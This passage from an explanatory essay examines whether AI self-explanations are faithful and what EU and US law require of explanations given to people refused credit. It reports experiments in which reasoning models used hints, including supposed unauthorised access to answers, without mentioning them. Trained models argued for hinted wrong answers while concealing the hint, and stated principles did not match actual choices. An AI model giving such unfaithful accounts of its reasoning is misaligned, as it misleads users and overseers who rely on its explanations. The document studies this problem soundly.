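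In April 2025, Anthropic, which develops Claude, reported a similar experiment on *reasoning models*, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The researchers asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. Hints included a claim that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer, an answer placed in data attached to the question, and a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. In one case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered D without a hint and C when the attached data pointed to C, but its chain of thought never mentioned the data.

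When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. For the group of hints that included unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Unfaithful chains of thought were on average substantially longer than faithful ones, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

Anthropic then trained models in settings that rewarded them for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to choose those answers more than 99% of the time, but in most settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. They often wrote arguments for the wrong answer instead. Because this training rewarded the answer rather than an explanation that people liked, it shows that a model can learn to use information that its explanations leave out without anyone approving of those explanations. Earlier training may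 still have influenced how the models wrote them.

An explanation that omits a hint has the same fault as the lender's letter that omits the postcode, even if everything else in it is true. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, add that nobody knows whether models recognise these hints as influences, and that we shouldn't expect a model to mention something it doesn't recognise. Whether models recognise the hints would affect how developers fix the problem, but the reader is equally badly informed either way. Anthropic also notes that the models could answer these questions without writing out their reasoning. A harder task might force them to include the steps they relied on.

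*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* warns that such tests become less informative as newer models stop following the hints. Some recent models can still be misled this way, however. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro an arithmetic problem, and both correctly answered 623. After the researchers added a short misleading statement, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten attempts and Gemini in all ten. When asked whether the statement would change their answer, both models said it wouldn't.

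### Carrying the one

Hint experiments show that an explanation has left something out, but not what the model did instead. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an attempt to find out by looking inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model adds 36 and 59, it uses two paths at once. One estimates the sum, while the other works out the last digit exactly. If the estimate is in the low to mid nineties and the last digit is 5, the answer must be 95.

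When someone asks Claude how it added 36 and 59 to get 95, it describes the method that children learn at school: add six and nine to get fifteen, write down the five and carry the one, then add three, five and one to get nine. The arithmetic is correct, and anyone who can add would accept the explanation, but it appears to be a false account of what the model did.

Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts, and that some of what researchers see may be produced by the tools themselves. The model could be doing something like carrying in the part they didn't capture. But the two paths they found are enough to produce the answer, and Claude mentions neither in its explanation.

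Whether the explanation is bad depends on what it is meant to explain. In an example from Agarwal and colleagues, a student who asks for the value of 5! needs to see 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120, not how a language model arrived at 120, which might have been from memory. Similarly, carrying the one is a good explanation of why 36 and 59 make 95, but a bad explanation of how Claude added them.

Anthropic suggests that the mismatch arises because the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating human-written explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing the arithmetic. If so, learning from human writing can produce plausible but unfaithful explanations even if training never rewards the model for gaining people's approval.

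The same model's explanations can also be faithful. When Claude computed the square root of 0.64, its chain of thought matched the computation the researchers found inside it, including taking the square root of 64. When it was asked to compute the cosine of a large number, it sometimes described a calculation that the researchers found no trace of. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to that answer.

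### Predicting a model's answers

Neither kind of study measures how much readers can learn from self-explanations in general. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* measures this by testing whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next.

The researchers used 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each model answered questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answers. Five language models then acted as observers. They had to predict the first model's answer about a similar case that differed in one or two features, once without seeing the explanation and once after reading it. There were 7,000 such pairs of cases. If A₀ is the observers' accuracy without the explanation and A₁ their accuracy with it, the explanation's score is

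(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

A score of 100% means the explanations removed all the observers' errors, and a negative score means they made the observers' predictions worse. GPT-5.2's explanations raised the observers' accuracy from 72.5% to about 82%, a score of 35%. Scores for the 18 models ranged from 11% to 37%, so the best model's explanations removed about a third of the errors.

For the Qwen 3 models, the explanations written for users helped observers more than the raw chains of thought did, even though the explanations averaged 135 words and the chains of thought averaged 722.

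Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between a car continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The stated principle would have kept the car going straight in both cases, so it did not determine the model's choices.

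The average also hides large differences between subjects. Explanations scored 42.8% on questions about diabetes but only 6.0% on moral dilemmas like this one, where one Gemma model's explanations scored −30%. Random variation in the models' answers accounts for only part of the shortfall. An observer who always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would have scored 77.8%, while the model's explanations scored 35.6%.

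### Explanations by another model

An explanation might help observers even if it doesn't depend on anything special about the model that wrote it. To test this, the researchers replaced each self-explanation with one written by a different family's model that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Score with its own explanations | Score with another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
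| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Self-explanations did better than other models' explanations in every family. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* takes this as evidence that models have *privileged access* to information about themselves that outsiders can't get from their answers. But the other models' explanations provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit, so most of what the observers learned was available to any capable model that could think of good reasons for the answer.

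The remaining tenth is open to dispute. A model's answers and explanations could both reflect the same general opinions, for example about which symptoms matter most, without the explanation reporting how the model reached its answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, cites a study in which models were no better at predicting their own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random their output is, than that of other models. Zeng and colleagues trained models to predict how likely a change to the prompt was to alter an answer. They found that models had no consistent advantage in predicting themselves, and that Qwen could predict Llama's behaviour better than Llama could.

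### Training models to describe themselves

Several groups have tried to make self-explanations more accurate by rewarding accuracy directly. Zeng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train three open models on questions about their own behaviour, treating each model's actual behaviour as the correct answer. All three improved overall on datasets not used in the training.

Cheah and colleagues trained two smaller models to mention an influence only when it had changed their answer. Their example is the sentence "Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report", from which a model might conclude that Jordan wanted to be helpful. If the researchers insert "secretly" and the model concludes instead that Jordan wanted to take credit, a faithful explanation should mention that word. If the answer stays the same, the explanation should leave the word out.

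The correlation between whether an inserted word affected the model's answer and whether the explanation mentioned it rose from near zero to as high as 0.664, where 1 would be perfect. A model couldn't achieve this by mentioning every inserted word, or none, because either would give a correlation of zero. But training on one kind of insertion had little effect on the correlation for the other kind. The researchers also judged which insertions mattered from each model's behaviour before training, so some of the improvement may come from changes in the models' answers.

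Cheah and colleagues did not measure whether people found the new explanations less convincing, which would have directly tested the conflict that Agarwal and colleagues suspected.

Training on a record of past behaviour might also teach a model to describe what it used to do rather than what it does now. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Introspective Coupling* by training Qwen3-8B to state how its answer would change without a particular part of the prompt, such as a hint. The original model's behaviour determined the correct responses. The training also changed some of the model's answers, so parts of the record became out of date. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the trained model's explanation matched its new behaviour in 79%, 82% and 63% of cases on three sets of questions. This happened only when the training also kept the model's behaviour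 close to the original.

So developers can improve self-explanations by rewarding accuracy, but these experiments trained models on narrow questions whose answers researchers could check. A model writing a letter to explain a refused loan would have to select the important influences from everything in the application.

### Consistency and computation

Parcalabescu and Frank object that tests of this kind measure *self-consistency* rather than fidelity. The tests compare what a model writes about itself with what it answers elsewhere, so they can show only whether its outputs agree with one another. Parcalabescu and Frank consider this agreement necessary for fidelity but not sufficient. A model might produce its answers by one computation and its explanations by another, and the two might not share parameters.

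They also ran existing tests on the same 11 models and five tasks, and the tests gave very different results. Their own measure uses Shapley values to compare how much each part of the input contributes to the answer and to the explanation. The measure comes closer to the model's workings, but they describe it as another measure of self-consistency.

The objection also applies to the prediction test. The false story about the clerk who reads the lender's applications would get a perfect score. Claude's explanation of its addition would not score highly, since an observer can predict correct sums without it, but the test wouldn't show that the explanation was false either.

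How much this matters depends on what fidelity is supposed to cover. The prediction test directly measures how well an explanation conveys the way a model's answers depend on its inputs, and it uses real cases from existing datasets rather than cases chosen to suit the explanation. Knowing how the answers depend on the inputs is most of what a refused applicant needs. Jacovi and Goldberg's definition requires accuracy about the model's reasoning process, and checking that requires looking inside the model.

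Guo and colleagues took pairs of prompts containing the same hint, chosen so that removing the hint would change their trained model's answer to one but not the other. They then copied small parts of the model's internal activity from one prompt to the other. Copies that shifted the answer also tended to shift the explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89. The correlation was 0.53 in a model trained without the constraint on its behaviour.

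This makes it unlikely that the trained model's answers and explanations come from entirely separate computations. It doesn't prove that the explanations are accurate, since Parcalabescu and Frank point out that shared parameters can also produce contradictory answers. The result also comes from one small model, whose explanations state only whether and how the answer would change.

### What a reader can foresee

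Prediction tests resemble Kim's test of understanding. Both test what someone can foresee after reading an explanation, not whether she likes it. Subtracting the observers' accuracy without the explanation also partly meets Kim's no-luck condition, because the explanation then gets no credit for predictions they would have got right anyway.

Kim wants to know what the actual audience can predict, but the observers in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* were language models. Explanations raised the accuracy of the three weaker observers by 11 to 12 percentage points, but that of the two stronger ones by only about 5, because the stronger ones already predicted well without explanations.

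The loan case shows how much the result can depend on the reader. Suppose two people know that the lender refused the applicant, and each must predict the lender's decisions about the six possible applicants who differ from her in one or two features. The lender refuses only one of the six. Both people then read "your debts are too high" and take it to mean that the lender refuses everyone with high debts and approves everyone else.

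| Prediction before reading the letter | Correct before | Correct after | Score of the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lender refuses all six | 1 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0.6 |
| The lender approves all six | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 | −1 |

The same true sentence helps one reader and misleads the other. A letter explaining that the lender refuses only people who have high debts and also live in a flagged postcode would score 1 for both readers.

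## What the law requires of explanations given to the people affected

Legal rules on explanations have to work for people with very different knowledge, because a lender can't know what each applicant already believes. They also have to work when the lender would prefer to reveal as little as possible. The main rules in the European Union and the United States all require the explanation to reflect the real decision, but they differ in their other requirements.

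### A phone contract for €10 a month

The leading European judgment is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to provide it.

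This right covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* reports that the CJEU ruled in 2023 that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if another company, such as a phone operator, "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

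Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secrecy meant it did not have to tell CK more than it already had. It had told her that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", and had sent her a score that suggested very good credit. The operator had refused her because of an assessment that found the opposite, so what Dun & Bradstreet told her appeared to be false as well as uninformative.

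An Austrian court ruled against the agency in 2019, but CK had to go to court again to enforce the ruling. The second court appointed an expert, who thought CK needed the mathematical formula, the value it assigned to each fact about her, and the ranges within which different facts received the same value. So that CK could check this information, the expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced with the same formula in the six months before and after hers.

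### Why a formula is not enough

The CJEU held instead that CK could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not meet this requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. A company must explain its model's result even if the model is complex.

The Court based this on the purpose of the right to information. The GDPR lets people express their view of an automated decision and contest it, and the Court held that the right to information exists mainly to make those rights effective. People can't properly contest a decision unless they understand the reasons for it, and a formula they can't read won't help them understand those reasons.

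The words "actually applied" require the explanation to be faithful, while the requirement that it be concise limits how complete it can be. For almost any modern model, an explanation that was perfectly complete in Gilpin and colleagues' sense, with every operation and parameter, would fail the Court's test.

The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. The judgment doesn't specify which changes a company must mention in such a counterfactual explanation, so a lender could still be selective. But the explanation must also let the person understand which of her personal data the company used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must be able to understand how the company used them. "Your debts are too high" doesn't meet this standard because it omits the applicant's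 postcode, which the invented lender also used.

A short explanation is hard for its recipient to check. The CJEU required Dun & Bradstreet to explain why the result it sent CK differed from the one that led to the refusal. If the company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much CK may see. An Austrian rule that generally denied access in such cases was incompatible with the GDPR. The authority or court may therefore see the formula even if CK does not, but its task under the judgment is to weigh the competing interests, not necessarily to test whether the explanation is accurate.

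### Article 86 of the AI Act

*Article 86* of the EU's AI Act also gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" when an organisation bases a decision about them on output from a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III of the act. The explanations must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. It does not cover systems used in critical infrastructure.

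Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* confirms that systems for evaluating people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, so the article covers loans. The article can also apply when an employee makes the final decision after looking at a score, a case the GDPR's right may not cover. In the loan case, debt and postcode both seem to be main elements of the refusal.

Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the general starting date of the AI Act. For Annex III systems, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed until 2 December 2027 only the duties in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which do not include Article 86. The amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* does not list Article 86 among the exceptions. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that obligations the amendments do not address keep their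 original starting dates.

It is less clear how useful the right is at present. The rules that classify systems as high-risk are in the postponed sections, so a lender might argue that no system will be high-risk until December 2027. An applicant could reply that Annex III already lists credit scoring. The applicant could add that the European Parliament and Council justified the delay by the lack of technical standards and national authorities, and that a lender can explain a refusal without either.

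The lender has a better argument under the rule for older systems. If a high-risk system was on the market or in service before the postponed date, the amended act applies to organisations using it only if its design changes significantly after that date. Read literally, this could exempt an existing credit model from Article 86 until it is significantly redesigned. For now, an applicant refused by a fully automated decision can rely more safely on the GDPR.

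### Principal reasons in the United States

American lenders have had to explain refusals for much longer. Under 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the principal reasons in an *adverse action notice*. Regulation B, which sets out the details, doesn't allow a lender to say only that the applicant failed to reach the required score.

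According to Shanklin and colleagues, the official interpretation of these rules says that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and that the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

Legislators required these notices because they expected that lenders who had to state their reasons would be less likely to discriminate, and because they wanted applicants to learn where they had fallen short and correct any errors. A convincing but false reason would defeat both purposes, because it could conceal discrimination and lead the applicant to correct the wrong thing.

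The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces these rules for many lenders, said in 2022 that they apply fully to decisions made by complex algorithms. It withdrew this guidance in 2025 along with many other documents, but the law, the notice requirement and the official interpretation are still in force.

A rule published in April 2026 made a more substantial change: it removed the *effects test* from Regulation B. Under that test, a practice could be unlawful because it disproportionately harmed a protected group, even if the lender didn't intend to discriminate. The ban on treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic remains. An applicant who learns that her postcode counted against her may therefore now have fewer grounds to challenge the decision under Regulation B, unless she can show that the lender flagged the postcode because of who lives there.

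### How one bank would choose the reasons

A requirement to state the principal reasons is of limited use without a way to identify them. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo proposed, and for which the bank later filed a patent application:

1. Group related features into factors that an applicant would recognise, such as credit history.
2. Choose an approved applicant, real or imaginary, as a reference.
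3. Use Shapley values to divide the difference between the two applicants' scores among the factors.
4. Report the factors with the largest shares.

Shanklin and colleagues apply their general account of fidelity to this procedure to ask which of its choices the law supports, and conclude that the law gives some guidance about the reference. A notice explains why the lender refused an application rather than approving it, so the comparison should reflect the standard for approval. One method the official interpretation accepts is to compare the applicant with those who scored at or slightly above the passing mark. The bank's procedure allows such a reference, but the bank's researchers illustrated the procedure with a much stronger applicant, whose values were at the 75th percentile in the favourable direction on every measure.

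The law doesn't settle how to treat factors that work together. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high use of available credit add 4 points of risk, but only in combination. Missed payments and recent credit inquiries independently add 3 and 2.5 points. Shapley values split the 4 points equally, giving 2 to each factor, so a notice limited to two reasons would name missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either of the unnamed factors would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either of the named ones. If the lender's record of the applicant's credit use was wrong, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

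Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would solve this problem, but it would miss both reasons when either is enough for the penalty. For example, if a lender refuses anyone who has high debts or a flagged postcode, changing only one of these makes no difference to an applicant who has both. Shanklin and colleagues therefore don't propose a replacement rule. A lender that uses Shapley values still has to justify using each factor's share of the score to decide what it tells the applicant.

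### Would "your debts are too high" pass in the United States?

The sentence is specific and describes one factor accurately, since the lender did score the applicant's debts. But it may omit another principal reason. Under the bank's procedure, whether it does depends on the reference used. The figures below use the invented lender's own score. The bank's researchers convert scores to a logarithmic scale, which doesn't change the order of the factors here.

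| Approved applicant used as the reference | Debt | Postcode | Job history |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three features (score 0.05) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| High debt, unflagged postcode, short job history (score 0.35) | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

The second reference is the approved applicant closest to the lender's limit of 0.5, which is the kind of reference the law favours. That applicant differs from this person only in postcode, so the postcode is the only reason, but the lender's letter leaves it out. With the first reference, debt is the main reason and the postcode is the second, so a lender that gave just one reason could cite debt.

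The official interpretation also allows comparison with the average of all applicants. In the population assumed earlier, 14% of applicants have high debts and 30% live in flagged postcodes. If the lender uses the Shapley values in the first row as points, the applicant does worse than average by 0.43 on debt and 0.21 on postcode. Debt again comes first, so two allowed methods can produce different main reasons.

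The letter would probably still fail. The applicant would have got the loan at another address, so it is hard to argue that her postcode was not a principal reason. But the lender could meet the American requirement by listing "level of debt" and "area of residence" without telling her that they counted against her only in combination. The counterfactual the CJEU suggested would be more useful to her than that list, provided it was about moving house.

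### Meaningfulness and accuracy as separate principles

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) separates the demands on an explanation more clearly than these laws do. In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), P. Jonathon Phillips and colleagues set out four principles for NIST:

- **Explanation:** the system provides evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
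- **Meaningful:** the people for whom the explanation is intended can understand it.
- **Explanation accuracy:** the explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output or the system's process.
- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

A system could follow the first two principles with a clear but false explanation, such as one that cites a missed payment that never happened. The third is meant to prevent this. Phillips and colleagues also recognise the trade-off between detail and readability but don't say how to balance the two, and their principles are voluntary. The CJEU's judgment does more to settle the balance, because it requires the explanation to be intelligible even if that means leaving out most of the computation.

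### Where the recipient's opinion counts

None of these rules makes the recipient's satisfaction the test of an explanation. Under the GDPR, the recipient must be able to understand the explanation and use it to contest the decision. Regulation B requires the reasons to be accurate and to include the principal ones. NIST's principle of meaningfulness concerns whether the recipient understands the explanation.

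Under Article 86, a person can ask for an explanation only if the decision affects her in a way that she *considers* harmful. Her opinion doesn't determine whether the explanation she gets is good enough, so a clear and accurate letter is still adequate if she rejects it, and a lender can't defend a false one by pointing out that she believed it.

The recipient's acceptance still matters in practice, because enforcement often begins with a complaint. The Austrian authorities looked into Dun & Bradstreet's explanation because CK was not satisfied with it. If she had accepted the company's explanation that her data received "equal weighting", the case might never have reached a court.

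### Explanation as part of a fair procedure

Buijsman (2026) argues in *Accuracy is not all you need!* that explanations of AI decisions are part of a fair procedure, whatever their effect on outcomes. He also argues that they can improve outcomes, since errors are harder to correct when nobody knows the reasons for a decision. He is responding to philosophers who doubt that people need explanations, because they think an accurate enough system will produce better outcomes than a less accurate one that people can understand.

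This second argument draws on several philosophers who think people should be able to speak up for their own interests and keep some control over their lives. To do so, they have to know how to present their case before a decision and how to object after it. On this view, it would matter whether people could influence decisions about themselves even if the outcomes were the same.

Buijsman points out that different objections require different information. The applicant needs to know what data the lender used before she can object that it has her address wrong, and she needs to know the reasoning before she can object that an address shouldn't make her debts count for more. Publishing a system's aims, error rates and known biases would help people who object to the system as a whole, but it wouldn't tell her what went wrong in her case.

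The argument supports fidelity more than acceptance, because an applicant can't contest reasons she has never heard. It gives acceptance some weight, since Buijsman cites work on procedural justice which holds that people's perceptions of fairness also matter. But if a letter made the applicant feel fairly treated while hiding that her postcode affected the decision, she couldn't object to its use.

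Buijsman thinks organisations can keep using opaque models as long as they can explain the *decision*, which is possible if the model has a suitable role. He describes a health insurer whose AI system pays claims automatically when they score highly enough. An employee examines the rest without AI assistance and can therefore explain any rejection. A lender could do the same by letting its model approve applications but never refuse them.

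This arrangement avoids having to explain the model's output to people who are refused, but the employee's explanation could be unfaithful too. People often rationalise their decisions afterwards, and nobody can rerun the employee's decision with a different postcode to check whether the postcode affected it. The employee also knows that the system declined to pay the claim, which might make her more suspicious of the claim. Even so, a claimant can question an employee and present new evidence, which meets much of the demand for a fair hearing.

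### When acceptance prevents a justified challenge

An explanation that someone accepts may discourage her from contesting a decision she would have been right to contest. In the experiment on imagined court rulings, explanations made people less inclined to appeal.

Suppose the refused applicant has recently moved out of the flagged postcode and the lender still has her old address. Her correct score is 0.35, so she should have got the loan. The lender tells her that her debts are too high. She knows they are high, so she accepts the explanation and doesn't appeal. Because the letter doesn't mention her postcode, she has no reason to check which address the lender used.

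A notice that listed both reasons would probably help her find the mistake, even if it annoyed her more. American law would help her if the lender treated her postcode as a principal reason, and European law would help if the lender told her which data it had used. Under either system, a lender that left out the postcode might go undetected, because the person best placed to complain would be satisfied with its letter.

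## Whether one explanation can meet both demands

*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* describes a dilemma with two horns. On Horn A, an explanation is faithful to the model but people can't make sense of it. For example, a loan applicant who gets the lender's whole formula may be unable to read it. On Horn B, people find the explanation clear and useful, but it is only loosely tied to what the model did. An applicant who is satisfied with the lender's letter may never find out what it left out.

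The paper's own experiment illustrates both sides of the dilemma. 166 online shoppers compared two explanations of why an AI system had judged a product review to be fake or genuine. One highlighted the words that contributed most to a trained classifier's verdict. The other was a short text by ChatGPT, which the researchers had instructed to mention the kinds of clues people look for themselves, such as awkward grammar or a story that contradicts itself. On a scale from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (text much better), the text scored 1.33 for satisfaction, 1.31 for understandability and 1.22 for trust.

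The highlighting came from the classifier's own computation, and some shoppers found it arbitrary. The researchers didn't ask ChatGPT to reproduce any model's decision process, and they didn't measure fidelity. ChatGPT had judged the reviews itself, so its explanation and the highlighting were about different systems. Ratings for satisfaction and understandability were almost perfectly correlated (about 0.99), which makes it hard to tell whether the shoppers understood the text better or just liked it more.

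The paper proposes *double accountability*: an explanation should account for both the model's procedure and the evidence in the review, and researchers should test it on both. This is sensible, but it doesn't settle which requirement should take priority when an explanation can't meet both.

The invented lender can meet both demands with one sentence about the applicant's debts and postcode. It would be on Horn A if it sent its formula to someone who can't read algebra, and on Horn B if it blamed a missed payment that never happened. Suzuki and Wang's theorem doesn't rule out short, faithful explanations of single decisions. The dilemma is more serious for a lender whose model combines hundreds of features, and most of the proposed solutions are meant for such models.

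### Models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, puts fidelity first. She argues that if a post hoc explanation always agreed with the model, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. A separate explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and people who rely on it may not know which. She concludes that for high-stakes decisions, organisations should use models that people can understand without a separate explanation.

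Rudin also denies that readable models are always less accurate. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018), for example, found that a simple model using only age and number of previous convictions predicted reoffending about as well as a commercial tool that used 137 variables.

Her argument works best against surrogate models, which imitate the original model across many cases. But an explanation can be exactly right about one decision without being able to replace the model. It may be true that the refused applicant "would have got the loan at an address outside the areas we flag", but a lender couldn't decide other applications from that statement alone.

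Making a model readable can also reduce its accuracy on some tasks. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) compared ordinary text classifiers with ones that first select some of the words and then decide from those words alone. Across three such methods and nine text datasets, selecting words first increased errors by 0% to 199%, though usually by less than 40%. These classifiers were neural networks, not the simple models Rudin recommends, and loan applications are usually tables of facts rather than text, so a lender should at least try a readable model before claiming it needs an unreadable one.

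The loan case shows a different limit of her proposal. The invented lender already uses a readable model, a single line of algebra, yet its letter to the applicant left out her postcode. A readable model lets an auditor find the omission in a minute, but it doesn't make the lender tell the applicant.

Using a readable model does not stop people from misreading what they are told. *Trust Oriented Explainable AI for Fake News Detection* (2026) suggests that readable models may be more reliable when the stakes are high, partly because explanations of opaque models can mislead people even when they are technically correct. People may mistake a correlation for a cause, or apply an explanation of one case to others. They could make both mistakes with a true sentence about a readable model.

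### Which simplifications are harmless

Critics of post hoc explanations call them rationalisations. They argue that a surrogate gives people only the illusion of understanding, because it works differently from the model and sometimes disagrees with it. Some philosophers reply that scientific models have the same two faults. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas by falsely assuming that its molecules never attract one another. Students who learn the law still come to understand something about gases.

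Philosophers call a deliberate, useful falsehood of this kind an *idealisation*. It makes a model simple enough to use. It can also show that a factor makes no important difference by setting it to zero, or leave out real influences so that people can concentrate on one pattern. LIME does all three when it fits a simple formula to a complex model's behaviour near one input. If the formula predicts that behaviour well, its simplicity is no reason to dismiss it.

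This answers the claim that a simplified explanation can never give people understanding. It doesn't show that any particular simplification is harmless. Emily Sullivan takes up that problem in her work on separating idealisation from deception. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) report her view that being false does not by itself make an idealisation worthless. If so, a test of whether a simplification is harmless has to consider what people use the falsehood for.

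The surrogate 0.15 + 0.8D gives the lender's exact scores for people who share the applicant's postcode and job history, but it has no term for postcode. An engineer who knows this can use it safely, just as a chemist can use the gas law if she remembers that it fails at high pressure. The applicant would probably take the missing term to mean that her postcode didn't matter. So the formula is an idealisation for the engineer but a deception for the applicant, unless the lender tells her where it stops working. Leaving out job history is harmless for both of them if they want to predict decisions, because job history never changes a decision.

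### What a faithful explanation does not show about the world

Even a perfect explanation of a model may not explain the phenomenon the model predicts. Oh and Jin consider scientists who train a model on some phenomenon, explain the model, and then treat the explanation as a discovery about the phenomenon. The scientists can check the model's reliability by comparing its predictions with real outcomes, and the explanation's faithfulness by comparing it with the model. Neither check tests whether the model works the way the phenomenon does, so improving both reliability and faithfulness would not establish that the explanation is true of the phenomenon.

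Suppose the lender's model predicts repayment very well, and that people in debt in the flagged postcodes default more often because a local factory has closed. A faithful explanation would say that the model considers debt in combination with postcode. If the applicant works elsewhere, the closure doesn't affect her, and moving house would get her the loan without making her any more likely to repay it.

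Oh and Jin allow that such an explanation can suggest a hypothesis, provided that scientists add other evidence, such as an established theory or an experiment on the phenomenon itself. This is a problem for double accountability, because the shoppers wanted one account to explain both why the system had called a review fake and why the review was fake. A single text can explain both, but its writer needs evidence about reviews as well as the system.

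### Giving reasons instead of computations

Zerilli argues in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that people who want to know whether a decision was justified often don't need an account of the computation. When a council bans tall buildings, residents expect to hear that it wanted to protect a park and believed that towers would spoil it. They don't expect an account of what happened in the councillors' brains. Zerilli thinks the same kind of explanation should be acceptable when a machine takes over a human role, unless there is a special reason to ask for more.

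Zerilli draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who observed that the easiest way to predict a chess computer is to treat it as a player that knows the rules and wants to win. Zerilli claims that describing machines in this way can produce explanations that are brief enough to understand and that let people predict what the system will do with new inputs much better than chance. Such explanations are often enough for judging a decision, even if they idealise what happens inside the system. He doesn't claim that machines literally have beliefs.

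His example is a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background. Treating the classifier as if it believed that snow indicates a wolf is enough to show that its reason was bad, without tracing the calculation through the network.

Zerilli accepts that a short explanation is sometimes not enough. In one medical model, having asthma raised pneumonia patients' predicted chance of recovery, probably because hospitals treated patients with asthma more aggressively. "The patient has asthma" would accurately describe the model's reason, but a doctor couldn't judge that reason without knowing about the treatment. Zerilli also wants fuller explanations when a system malfunctions or when the short explanation is a poor guide to the system's decisions, as "your debts are too high" is for people outside the flagged postcodes.

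Prediction is a weaker guide when two reasons are correlated. Zerilli imagines a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race. An explanation that cited race would be partly misleading, since the model doesn't use race, but he thinks it would still be valuable if it predicted the scores accurately. Similarly, suppose nearly everyone in the lender's flagged postcodes belongs to one ethnic group. "We refuse members of this group who have high debts" would predict almost every decision. It would help someone who suspected discrimination, but not an applicant who needed to discover that the lender had her old address. She needs to know which fact the model actually used, so an explanation that gives reasons instead of computations still needs fidelity.

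His comparison with people also sets an uncertain standard, because he asks that explanations of machines be at least as accurate as those human decision-makers give, while conceding that it may be impossible to measure how accurate those are. He adds that the systems he has in mind aren't sophisticated enough to have deceptive motives. That is reasonable for the classifiers he discusses, but a language model's explanations of its own outputs can omit what influenced them, whether or not the model has a motive to deceive.

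### Letting the purpose set the standard

Zerilli is mainly concerned with one purpose, judging whether a decision was justified. In *Explanatory pragmatism*, Nyrup and Robinson (2022) define explainability for any purpose. On their definition, something is explainable to an audience in a given conversation to the extent that the explainer can convey information that lets the audience draw the inferences about it that the conversation's purposes require.

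Their main case is a model that predicts whether patients with brain injuries will regain consciousness. It combines only nine features, including the patient's age and measures of activity in known brain areas. Researchers can easily compare these with earlier findings, so the model is highly explainable to them for the purpose of further research. Whether it is explainable to a doctor deciding on a patient's treatment is a separate question, because the doctor needs to draw different inferences.

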